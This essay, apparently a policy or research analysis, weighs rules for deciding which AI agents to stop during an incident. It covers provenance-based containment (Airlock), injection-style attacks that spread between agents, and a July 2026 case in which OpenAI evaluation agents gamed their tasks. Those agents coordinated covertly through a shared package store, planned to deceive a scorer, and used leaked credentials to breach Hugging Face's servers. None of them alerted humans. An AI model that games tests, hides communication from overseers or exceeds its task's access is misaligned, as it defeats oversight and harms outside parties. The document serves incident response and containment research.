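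The payments agent is the best agent to pause because the money cannot leave without it. The staff member can pause it within the ten minutes without knowing whether an attacker or a clerical error changed the bank details. The company could even write a rule in advance that pauses the payments agent whenever the monitor flags a changed account. Stopping the orchestrator would be less reliable, since the payments agent might continue without it.

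The epidemic account is less useful here. Training agents to resist unsafe plans would not help much, because none of the company's agents has adopted one. They are doing their ordinary jobs with a wrong number. RogueHandoff-20 includes an accounts-payable task, but on that task each of the four main models had the same outcome whether it inherited the unsafe work or was asked for it directly.

Holding the payments agent would delay the 30 correct payments and leave the false details in the supplier file. If the company released the agent an hour later without correcting the file and the batch, the €48,000 would still go to the stranger. The staff member could hold only the suspicious payment and let the others go through. But to decide that, they would need to know what the payments agent was about to do with the false details, which its position in the network does not reveal.

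## The case for judging by present contribution to harm

A staff member applying the contribution test to the invoice case would look for whatever is about to move the €48,000 and stop it.

### What the operator has to establish

Before stopping an agent, the operator has to establish that the harm is serious enough, that the agent's activity helps cause it, and that the agent is contributing now or is about to.

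The operator should decide in advance which harms are serious enough to justify shutting down or isolating an agent, because agents make small mistakes all the time. In the smart-home service described earlier, Zhan and colleagues aimed to stop any command based on the corrupted schedule from reaching a device, but they tolerated wrong answers to users. A hospital would presumably set a different threshold.

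Unlike the other two tests, this one requires a causal link between the agent and the harm. An agent can run on a suspect model, or sit at the centre of the network, without contributing to the harm.

The timing requirement excludes an agent that supplied false data yesterday and has since finished. An agent that has yet to take its harmful action is included, because stopping it after the money has left would be useless. "About to" is vague, but an operator could reasonably treat a contribution as imminent once further delay would leave too little time to prevent it.

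### Why present contribution is attractive

The strongest argument for the contribution test is that operators stop agents to prevent harm, and stopping an agent that contributes nothing to the harm prevents none of it. Status and role rules can both interrupt harmless work, such as the furniture maker's 30 correct payments, while under the contribution test operators stop only what is helping to cause the loss.

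A stop based on present contribution is also justified only while the agent is contributing to the harm, whereas an agent on a banned model version stays banned until somebody changes the rule.

The operator also does not have to know whether anyone meant harm. Registration and valid permissions do not protect an agent from being shut down or isolated, and its owner gains nothing by re-registering it under a new name.

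All this assumes that the operator can identify the cause of the harm before the harm happens, a large assumption that needs separate treatment.

### When any one of several agents would be enough

Under what lawyers call the "but for" test, an agent is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test fails when the harm could have come about in more than one way.

Suppose three agents each relay a false instruction to a payments agent, which will pay if it receives the instruction from any of them. Removing any one relay would not stop the payment, because the other two agents also sent the instruction. Judging each agent by whether the payment would have gone out without its relay would therefore clear all three, even though there would be no payment if none of them had relayed the instruction.

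Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by asking the question under changed circumstances. Roughly, an action is a cause if the harm would depend on it in some contingency, for example if the other two relays had kept quiet. Their full definition has further conditions to rule out false causes. They then count the changes. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before the harm depended on the action, the action's degree of responsibility is

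1/(1 + k)

For each relay, k is 2, so each has a degree of 1/3. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election won by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides before any single vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result were 6–5, each of the six voters on the winning side would have a degree of 1.

The operator has to stop all three relays, because the payment still goes out if only one or two are stopped. A degree of 1/3 is therefore not a weak reason for stopping an agent. Chockler and Halpern make a similar point about reliable systems. If any one of three states is enough for a program to do its job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the program still works if any two fail. In the relay case, the same redundancy lets the harm continue. A rule that spared every agent with a degree below one half would spare all three relays.

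| How the agents combine | Degree of each | Agents the operator has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents relay an instruction, and any one is enough | 1/3 | 3 |
| Eleven agents approve a payment that needs six approvals | 1/6 | 6 |
| Three agents perform three steps, all of them necessary | 1 | 1 |

In each of these cases, the degree is one divided by the number of agents the operator has to stop, so a lower degree means the operator has to stop more of them. The degree may be more useful afterwards, when the agents' owners argue about who should pay, although Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law can make one wrongdoer pay for all the damage. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

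According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985 that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Any one of the three relays, together with the payments agent, is sufficient for the false payment, and the payments agent alone is not, so each relay is a cause. This test probably suits an operator better than a fraction, since the operator only needs to know whether an agent is a cause.

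Either method depends on how the operator describes the network. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) stresses that an action is a cause only relative to a model, and that there may be no single right model. In his example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. If either alone could start the fire, someone would have to prevent both to avoid it. If the wood is so wet that the fire takes both, preventing one is enough. He also notes that a model of lung cancer with no variable for smoking cannot identify smoking as a cause. Similarly, an operator whose model leaves out a file that agents share would miss what an agent contributes to harm through that file.

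These definitions are also hard to use for prevention because they apply to harm that has already happened. An operator who wants to act in time has to apply them to a forecast.

### Following the false data

Airlock, the containment system that Zhan and colleagues built, makes this forecast by following data through the network.

Judging agents by their present contribution to harm starts with a provenance record. Every computer in the network runs a supervising program that agents must go through to exchange data, start other agents or operate a device. The agents hold no device credentials themselves. The program logs each event, and a central coordinator combines the logs into a graph that links each output to the tasks that used it.

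When an alert names a faulty output, the coordinator marks that output as tainted, and any task that uses it from then on becomes tainted too. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, the system assumes it used everything it received. This assumption makes the system less likely to miss a tainted task but more likely to stop a clean one.

The coordinator next traces forward from the faulty output to the tasks that are still running and the actions they could take. Cancelling the actions already in the queue would not be enough. In the researchers' workflow tests, the agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions when the late alert arrived, and the other 75 would have come from work that had not yet run.

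Airlock then offers two responses. The default, full quarantine, pauses every tainted task, revokes its permission to act on anything outside, and holds back its outputs. This takes no calculation, but a paused agent also stops doing its harmless work.

The alternative is a minimum cut. The coordinator draws a graph of the running tasks, with the tainted ones at one end and the protected devices at the other. Each available hold or revocation removes certain links and is weighted by a rough estimate of the healthy work it would interrupt. The software looks for the set of measures with the lowest total weight that leaves no path from a tainted task to a protected device. In the smart home described earlier, this meant revoking the assistant's lamp access.

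A measure that arrives too late is worthless, so the software counts one against a harmful action only if

current time + β + L < d

where d is the earliest time at which the action could take effect, L is the time allowed for the command to reach the right computer, and β is a small allowance for planning. By default L is 400 milliseconds and β is 50, so the software gives no credit for stopping an action due within 0.45 seconds. When the researchers slowed the controls down, a version that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in 1 of 12 runs, while the version with deadlines let none through.

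Airlock adds temporary holds where needed while the agents keep working. It lifts the holds that the cut doesn't need only after every computer has confirmed its orders and the coordinator has caught up with the logs. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted action can reach a protected device after this point, as long as the alert named the true sources and every action has to pass through the system. The proof does not cover actions that take effect earlier.

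### How tracing performed

The table compares tracing with cruder responses to the late alert in the smart-home test. The numbers are averages over five runs, counted from the alert.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Tainted answers | Automation commands completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the source's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
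| Trace, then quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Trace, then make the cheapest cut | 0 | 33 | 10 |

Rejecting the faulty source came too late to protect the lamp. Stopping the team protected the lamp but also shut down the assistant. Both kinds of tracing protected the lamp and preserved all 10 of the independent automation agent's commands.

This is weaker support for tracing than it first appears, because full quarantine did no better than the much cruder measure of stopping the team, which also kept the 10 automation commands. By then, no response could produce a correct answer. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the source worked best, with all 45 answers correct, compared with an average of 9 for each kind of tracing.

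The early result also depended on what the researchers counted as harm. In simulations of the early alert, the cut that lost the least value prevented every wrong answer when the researchers gave tainted answers no value, but let 13,556 wrong answers through when they counted tainted answers as useful work.

The evidence is clearer in a second test, where agents running on several companies' language models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar in which the researchers had corrupted one booking. With either kind of tracing, no wrong lamp command or room announcement got through after the alert. When the bad booking entered through the main planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the least disruptive cut kept the assistant running, and it answered five of them correctly.

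The researchers also ran 54 tests on workflows with seven agents. Rejecting the source prevented all further harm in 3 tests, and stopping its team did so in 15. Three other methods prevented all further harm in every test. Of the healthy work at risk, stopping every task downstream of the source preserved a median of 38%, full quarantine preserved 83%, and the minimum cut preserved 100%.

It is less clear whether the cut is worth the effort. In matched runs, it preserved only about 4 percentage points more work than quarantine, a gap that could be due to chance. When the fault spread as aggressively as the test allowed, the cut preserved all the healthy work and quarantine preserved 54%, but that result comes from only ten pairs of runs. Across 1,860 simulated pairs with spreading faults, quarantine preserved slightly more than the cut.

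Zhan and colleagues report 1,832 runs on their test network, 161 with language models in the meeting rooms and 24,266 in simulation. The paper is a preprint, and the researchers tested their own system. The faults did not adapt to avoid detection, as an attacker might. In the main tests, the researchers also told the system where the fault began, which a real operator may have to find out. Several predictions they had recorded in advance were wrong, including that the cut would contain spreading faults more often than a simpler form of tracing. In a stress test with 63 agents, the coordinator fell behind on the logs, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm.

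An agent can also be tainted without contributing to harm, because taint records exposure, and an agent may read a false number without using it. In a trial with coding agents, three writes of outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as tainted. An operator who stops everything tainted therefore applies a broader rule than the contribution test. The cut comes closer to that test because it blocks only paths that could end in a protected action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance records, suggests that a record of a multi-agent failure should include a counterfactual trajectory, an account of what would have happened if the faulty step had gone differently. That would be better evidence of causation, but it is hard to see how an operator could produce it during an incident.

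### Stopping an action instead of an agent

The least disruptive intervention in Airlock often left the contributing agent running and removed one of its capabilities. This suggests that the right target is sometimes an action or a permission rather than a whole agent.

Chockler and Halpern's theory supports the same conclusion. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that their approach assigns responsibility to events rather than to individuals or groups. Paying the stranger and paying a glue supplier are separate events, even if the same agent does both. On a strict reading of the contribution test, the operator may stop only the payment to the stranger.

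Stopping the action can also be safer than pausing the agent. Suppose the furniture maker has a backup payments agent that pays whatever the main one fails to pay. If the staff member pauses the main agent, the backup sends the €48,000. Holding the payment at the connection to the bank would stop both agents from sending it, even if the staff member forgot that the backup exists.

But this works best when the agent causes harm through a few actions that the operator can name. Zhan and colleagues simulated a rule that held only the protected actions of tainted agents and let the agents keep running. When faults did not spread, the rule matched the minimum cut in 839 of 840 runs. When faults did spread, it prevented all further harm about 5 percentage points less often, because the agents still running tainted others. In that situation, an agent's messages also contribute to harm, so the operator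 has grounds to isolate it. An attacker who controls an agent might also respond to one blocked action by trying another, and at some point it makes more sense to stop the agent altogether.

### The innocent relay

A common objection is that the test doesn't distinguish an agent that makes up a false instruction from one that passes it on in good faith, because both contribute equally to the harm. The test may even treat the second agent more harshly, because the first stops contributing once it has finished its part.

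One reply, as with the role test, is that stopping an agent need not imply blaming it. Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew, or should have known, before acting. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of responsibility may be 1, while the degree of blame, judged by what the doctor knew, is 0. A relay that had no reason to doubt the instruction is in a similar position. Its innocence matters when people decide who should pay for the damage or whether to use the relay again, but it does not make the next message less harmful.

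Sparing the relays can also defeat the purpose of the stop. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a defence that dealt only with attacking agents to one that also dealt with the agents they had misled. Under the narrower defence, the success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for attacks through memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools.

The operator can still treat relays more gently. Zhou and colleagues replace an attacking agent with a harmless one, but they keep a misled agent in the network and only remove the malicious content from its replies. Other researchers clean the agents' memories. In a test with 1,000 agents, the method in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) removed 97.7% of the threats but also 19.4% of the harmless content. *Cowpox* (2025) spreads a cure from agent to agent, much as the infection spreads. It restored more than 95%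 of infected agents even though the defender controlled only about 3% of the network. Each method's designers ran these tests, so independent results might be less favourable.

The objection is therefore a reason not to terminate a relay, since doing so could destroy useful work because of someone else's mistake. It is a much weaker reason against a short hold or a corrected message.

The contribution test may still let the source of the false data keep operating, which is awkward. If the source is about to send more, the operator can block it. If it has finished, the test gives no reason to act, and an operator who wants to keep it out would need another ground, such as its status as a compromised agent. An agent that contributes on and off is even harder to classify, a problem that also arises in the law of war.

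### Knowing when a contribution has ended

The test requires the operator to lift a stop when the agent stops contributing to harm, but it may be difficult to recognise when that happens. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) studies faults that outlast the session in which they began. In one example, an agent sets up a shared tool to write dates in the agent's preferred format. Another agent later calls the tool by name, gets dates in a format it didn't expect and draws wrong conclusions from them. An ordinary log shows only that the call succeeded.

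In Wang's experiments, planted preferences still affected every model checked after ten turns. Along a chain of four agents, the contamination rate rose from 40% at the first stage to 75% at the last. Some samples were small, with ten runs for one persistence result, and Wang has withdrawn several earlier significance tests. Even so, an operator who ends an agent's run and does nothing else could find the same fault the next day in an agent that had no part in the incident.

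The operator should therefore also repair what the agent left behind before lifting the stop. Few tools help with this. Most current systems detect faults, block actions or enforce policies, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*. It recommends that when a system finds a false item in memory, it should also find the later claims and actions that relied on that item.

Airlock has related weaknesses. Its revocations are permanent, so someone has to grant the permission again once the danger has passed. It also cannot automatically detect a repair. An agent that opens a tainted document to correct it has used tainted data, and in the trial with coding agents, the system kept recalculating its response while the agents were fixing the text. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting a person declare the corrected version clean.

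### Contribution in the invoice network

If every step was necessary, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the invoice reader, the records agent, the orchestrator and the payments agent each a degree of responsibility of 1 for the expected loss. The money would be safe if any one of them acted differently. The staff member therefore can't decide which agent to stop from causation alone.

The timing matters because only the payments agent still has something to do, and only one of its 31 payments leads to the loss. The staff member should hold that payment and let the other 30 go through. The monitor keeps running because it has contributed nothing to the loss.

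Whether the company can do this depends on how it organises the work. If the payments agent handles the batch as one task and loads the whole supplier file, a system like Airlock would mark the task as tainted and might hold all 31 payments. If each payment is a separate task that reads only one supplier's details, only the €48,000 payment is tainted. The company makes this choice when it designs the network, probably without thinking about incidents.

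The false entry in the supplier file also needs a hold, since the timber supplier's next invoice would use it. Both holds can end once someone has confirmed the right account with a person at the supplier and corrected the file and the batch. Asking the outside agent would not be enough, because it might repeat the false number. If it did, that would be a new contribution to the harm, and the company could then block its messages.

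## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under each test

The furniture maker has to choose among six agents. OpenAI had tens of thousands running in July 2026, and for more than a week it did not know that about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face.

The two main accounts, both published on 26 August 2026, are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For the second, the investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and the messages the agents sent each other. Two of the investigators work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the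 attack, for much of the reading, so their counts are approximate and may contain undetected errors.

### How the attack developed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string of text by exploiting a specific weakness in a program. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, but all of them could reach a shared store of software packages.

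OpenAI had not realised how many of the tasks were impossible. According to its report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed came from those 198. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the store and began leaving messages there. On 8 July an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the same message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

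The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But they had read a research paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the answer, so they started several large projects to deceive the scorer. OpenAI was running no such check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, mainly because agents hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked.

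On 10 July an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it obtained data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon another agent, JAN183411, ran commands on the servers and began assigning work to others. OpenAI says its agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

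### How the two companies tried to stop it

OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and paused some evaluations. On 6 July it brought a rebuilt store online, without the old messages. It restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July, and on 8 July newly started agents were already exchanging messages through the new store. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of its incident response had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered.

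Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access to its systems. The same day, it asked Modal, a cloud provider, to lock them out of a customer's hacked workspace that they had been using as a base. Some of the agents did not recognize that they had been cut off. One attributed the error message to an overloaded server and decided to wait.

Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

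OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only after a new alert on 19 July. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, and on 20 July it found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face. It then disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but six days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

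### Stopping the whole run or the whole model

Suppose OpenAI had understood what was happening on the afternoon of 11 July. The three tests would have picked out very different groups.

| Test | Agents to stop | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Status, by evaluation | Every agent working on ExploitGym | Tens of thousands |
| Status, by model | Every agent on the internal research model | About 95% of those involved in the attack, plus any doing unrelated work |
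| Role | The agents that ran the board or supplied it with tools and credentials | Eleven main coordinators of the attack, plus the main suppliers |
| Contribution | The attackers, and any agents whose messages were helping them | About 700, plus an unknown share of the other 500 |

Stopping every agent in the evaluation would have been the easiest choice, since all or nearly all of the attackers were working on ExploitGym. It would also have stopped many agents that had never seen the board. If there were 20,000 agents, the attackers made up only 3.5%. But the innocent agents were taking a test that OpenAI could run again later, so stopping them would have done little harm compared with the damage to Hugging Face.

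Stopping agents by model would have worked less well against this attack. The research model drove most of it, but about 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these ran code on a Hugging Face machine, and another copied part of a private dataset. Stopping every Sol agent as well would have cut off OpenAI's customers, who use the same model with its safeguards switched on.

Those safeguards seem to matter a great deal. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary tests, running the models with the software and instructions that customers get could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. If it is correct, it is a further reason to define the class by an agent's instructions and safeguards as well as its model version.

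A ban on the research model would also not have covered the events of 19 July, when agents on a different model, in a separate evaluation, found material that the earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. The version that OpenAI found on 29 July shows that a ban can fail even inside one company if the company's list of its own models is incomplete.

### Losing the coordinators

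Part of the incident resembles an experiment on the role test. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably killed them. All eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning.

The attack slowed but did not end. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents went on to collect credentials from Hugging Face machines in four cloud regions, download a private 731-megabyte file and copy source code. By 13 July a new agent, CDA23, had become an important coordinator, probably of both the remaining attack and a renewed effort against OpenAI's own store.

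This is evidence against relying on the role test alone, but its strength is hard to judge. Many ordinary agents disappeared along with the coordinators, and the survivors may have lost interest because they were finding nothing useful about the scorer. The coordinators had also already had most of a day to spread their methods, so stopping them at noon on 11 July might have done more good.

Stopping the board's founder is less likely to have prevented the attack. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier. Before its run ended, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a successor with a much larger budget, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big]. The successor directed hundreds of agents, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had received work traceable to it. But it was not one of the attack's main coordinators. A list of important agents drawn up on 9 July would therefore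 have been out of date two days later.

Many agents also joined without orders. An AI classifier labelled the reasons that 100 agents had for joining in the busiest hour, and it found a direct assignment or a division of labour in only 25 cases and an interest in the scorer in 97. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, but most of the agents would probably have had a reason to attack even if no coordinator had asked them to.

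The supplier 38148c may have been a better target, since it provided both the credentials and the first successful method. But until it posted them, it was one agent among hundreds, with no special position. An operator would have identified it by what it did, which is closer to the contribution test. After that, stopping it would not have prevented other agents from using what it had posted.

### The 700 attackers and the other 500

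The agents attacking Hugging Face clearly meet the contribution test, which does not require malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but Hugging Face still had to stop it.

The 700 agents may not all have been contributing at the same time, though, since Wijk and colleagues warn that some joined only briefly before moving on to other work. Under a strict reading of the test, OpenAI would have to release those agents and then watch for their return.

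The other 500 are harder to judge. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, so at most about 50 of the 500 non-attackers came from that group. The rest may have finished their runs before the attack, or found the board later and not taken part. The investigators' main findings do not cover what most of them did.

One agent concluded that another was acting maliciously and decided not to take part in the attack. A second avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the risk, but kept using stolen credentials. No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it.

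The status test would have stopped every agent, including the one that refused to take part. The contribution test would have spared that agent unless it was helping the attackers in some other way. It didn't warn anyone, but silence alone would hardly count as a contribution. OpenAI might still have wanted to preserve the agent's records, since the agent had noticed what was going on.

Some non-attackers probably helped. On 9 July, two days before the breach, agents broke into the Modal customer's workspace, which others later used as a base for the attack. The test would not cover any agent that broke in but had finished by 11 July, even though the workspace was still open to the others.

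The number of other contributors among the 500 depends on how broadly one reads "helps to cause". Nearly every agent on the board had worked on deceiving the scorer, which was the attackers' main reason for going to Hugging Face. If that work were enough, the test would cover almost all 1,200 agents and lose its advantage over a rule against every agent on the board. It seems more reasonable to include only agents whose messages, tools or credentials the attackers were using. To apply this narrower reading, OpenAI would have needed a record of where everything on the board came from. The investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them, but about 7% of the transcripts they checked contained faked results that agents had planted. The fakes they found were all small experiments.

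The contribution test would also have allowed OpenAI to act much earlier. By 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents had taken administrator control of the store, so harm was already under way inside OpenAI. The other two tests would also have justified stopping at least some agents at that point. The on-call staff probably underestimated how serious the activity was, and a better rule for choosing among agents would not have corrected that mistake.

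OpenAI now plans to resolve such doubts in favour of stopping. Its teams are expected to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. In an emergency, the company would therefore mostly apply a status test.

### What the early stops left in place

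When OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, it blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator access and removed a shared password. But the new store still let agents leave messages for each other, and ExploitGym still contained impossible tasks. The research model had also been trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI later found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels during training, which had reinforced the habit. Deleting the old messages could not remove this habit because it was stored in the model's weights.

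A stop aimed only at the agents involved in June would have failed, however carefully OpenAI had chosen them. The agents that started on 7 July were new. They had no position in any network and had not yet contributed to anything, so there was no reason to stop them under either the role test or the contribution test. A status rule against the research model would have kept most of them from running, but the Sol agents would still have faced the same impossible tasks and been able to reach the same store.

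Hugging Face's response on 13 July had the opposite gap. It protected Hugging Face, but the board and the agents' incentive to cheat remained, and agents had already turned back to OpenAI's store. A later group of agents rediscovered the board, and on 19 July the agents on the other model used what earlier agents had left behind. The board worked like the shared file in the star network described earlier. None of the three tests would have identified it, because it was not an agent. OpenAI eventually removed the store from this part of its research systems.

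Still, Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after the first breach without choosing which agents to stop. It closed off what they were attacking, much as the furniture maker could hold the €48,000 at its connection to the bank. This worked because the agents needed access that Hugging Face controlled.

Nobody applied any of the three tests by itself in July, so comparing them means guessing how 1,200 agents would have reacted. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate, given it tasks it could not complete, and turned off its safeguards. All the agents belonged to one company, which could shut down tens of thousands of them without asking permission and lose little more than test results. In a hospital or a payments network with several owners, stopping everything would be much harder to justify, and the more selective tests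 might look better than they do here.

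## The same choice in the law of war and the ethics of defence

Armies face a similar choice about whom they may attack. The law of armed conflict judges some people by their status, some by their function and others by what they are doing at the time. Lawyers have argued for years over how to treat someone who is dangerous only some of the time, a problem that the contribution test also raises.

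Comparing soldiers with the furniture maker's agents is an analogy, because nobody wrote these rules to decide which software to stop. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), two Dutch military scholars examine AI as a weapon, such as malware that finds and exploits targets without human help. The analogy is weakest where the law depends on the fact that attacks kill people.

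### Soldiers, fighters and civilians

Under the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties do not define direct participation, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held five meetings with legal experts between 2003 and 2008. Its legal adviser Nils Melzer then set out the ICRC's own reading, which does not bind states, in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009).

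| Who | When an opponent may attack them | Closest test for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a state's armed forces, except medical and religious staff | At any time, unless they surrender or can no longer fight | Status |
| Members of an armed group who have a "continuous combat function" | At any time while they have that function, with the same exceptions | Role |
| Civilians | Only during each act of direct participation | Contribution |

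An enemy may attack an army cook who has never fought, because the cook belongs to the army. Armed groups rarely have uniforms or membership lists, so Melzer defines membership by what a person does for the group. Only those whose lasting job is to prepare, carry out or command hostile acts count as members. A person the group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight is a member even before taking part in an attack. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists are not members, however much the group depends on them.

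An agent would have the equivalent of a continuous combat function only if its regular job included the harmful acts. This is narrower than the role test, under which the furniture maker could stop its orchestrator simply for being the orchestrator.

### What counts as a direct part

For civilians, Melzer sets three criteria, and an act has to meet all of them.

- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects.
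- **Direct causation:** the act is likely to cause that harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that is likely to do so.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict by harming the other.

The second criterion addresses how far back along a chain of causes an operator may go, which the contribution test leaves open. Someone who plants a bomb takes a direct part in hostilities. In Melzer's view, someone who assembles it in a workshop does not, although the experts disagreed about some bomb-makers. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front takes a direct part, but one who drives it from the factory to a port does not.

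It also does not matter whether the harm would have happened anyway. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part in hostilities even if the ambush would have succeeded without that lookout. The law therefore treats redundant contributors much as the contribution test treats the three relays described earlier. A financier, by contrast, may be indispensable to an army and still keep civilian protection.

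This distinction would help to sort the 500 agents that did not join in the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that gave the attackers credentials for the company's servers resembles a person who sends targeting information to an air force, and so takes a direct part in hostilities. An agent that only worked on deceiving the scorer is more like a worker in a munitions factory. The agents that broke into the cloud workspace two days earlier are harder to place. If they wanted a base for this attack, they were preparing a specific act. If they were collecting access that might be useful later, they were building general capacity.

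The same distinction makes "about to" less vague. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for the next day's attack counts as part of the attack because it is linked to a specific operation. Moving the same bombs to a store for some future use has no such link, so it does not count. By this standard, the payments agent is taking part as soon as it starts preparing the €48,000 payment, even if the money will not leave for another ten minutes.

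Belligerent nexus is hard to apply to AI agents, because they often do harm that nobody intended. Melzer judges the nexus by the purpose of the operation and not by each participant's state of mind, so even children and people forced to fight can lose civilian protection. But he makes an exception for a driver who doesn't know there is a remote-controlled bomb in the truck. That driver is not meaningfully taking part and keeps it.

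The payments agent is in much the same position as the driver. If the furniture maker copied the law word for word, it would have to spare the agent it most needs to stop. But soldiers can still attack the bomb, provided they weigh the probable harm to the driver against the military advantage. Similarly, the staff member can hold the payment. If the payments agent has no interests of its own, it is more like the truck than the driver.

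### The revolving door

A civilian who fights on Monday night, farms on Tuesday and fights again on Wednesday night loses protection from attack during each fight and regains it afterwards. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". Melzer describes it as an integral part of the law, not a malfunction, because it prevents attacks on people who pose no military threat at the time. He also argues that nobody can reliably predict what a civilian will do next, even one who has fought repeatedly. Between hostile acts, the authorities can still use force against the farmer, but only under the stricter rules for policing and self-defence.

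Melzer does not extend this protection to members of armed groups. Soldiers in the regular army they fight can be attacked at any time, so letting group members regain protection each time they stop fighting would give the group an advantage and encourage its members to farm by day and fight by night. A member regains protection only by giving up their combat function, for example by moving away for good and returning to civilian life.

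The guidance was controversial even among the experts the ICRC had consulted. A significant number, including the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, asked the ICRC to remove their names, and it eventually published the guidance without naming any participants. In a 2010 critique, Schmitt argued that the guidance repeatedly favours humanity over military necessity, and that states will be sceptical of rules that make it harder for them to win. He also described an alternative that several experts preferred, in which members of armed groups would remain civilians but lose their protection until they left the group. If an opponent could not tell whether a member had left, the member would bear the risk of a mistake, because the law never envisaged that person fighting.

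Some lawyers would take a similar view of individuals who keep returning to the fight. The ICRC (2008) recorded arguments for and against a continuous loss of protection in such cases. In a 2006 judgment that Melzer quotes, Israel's High Court of Justice held that a civilian who joins a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of hostile acts, with short rests between them, does not regain protection during the rests because each is merely preparation for the next act. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* also rejects revolving-door protection for people who repeatedly take part in hostilities. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the manual with the ICRC's position.

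Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, objected to the definition of a continuous combat function. He pointed out that an enemy can attack an army's cooks and supply clerks at any time, but under Melzer's guidance, people who do the same jobs for an armed group keep their protection. Melzer compares these people with the private contractors who accompany an army, who are also civilians. He also warns that basing membership on loose affiliation or family ties would invite error and abuse. Melzer defended the guidance in a later article, which Just Security cites as a reply to Schmitt on a different dispute, over civilians who shield a military target with their bodies.

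The critics are right that a person who attacks every few nights is dangerous between attacks. But Melzer is right that soldiers often cannot tell this person from a neighbour who fought once under pressure, so soldiers who are allowed to target repeat attackers at any time will also kill some of these neighbours.

### An agent that is harmful only at intervals

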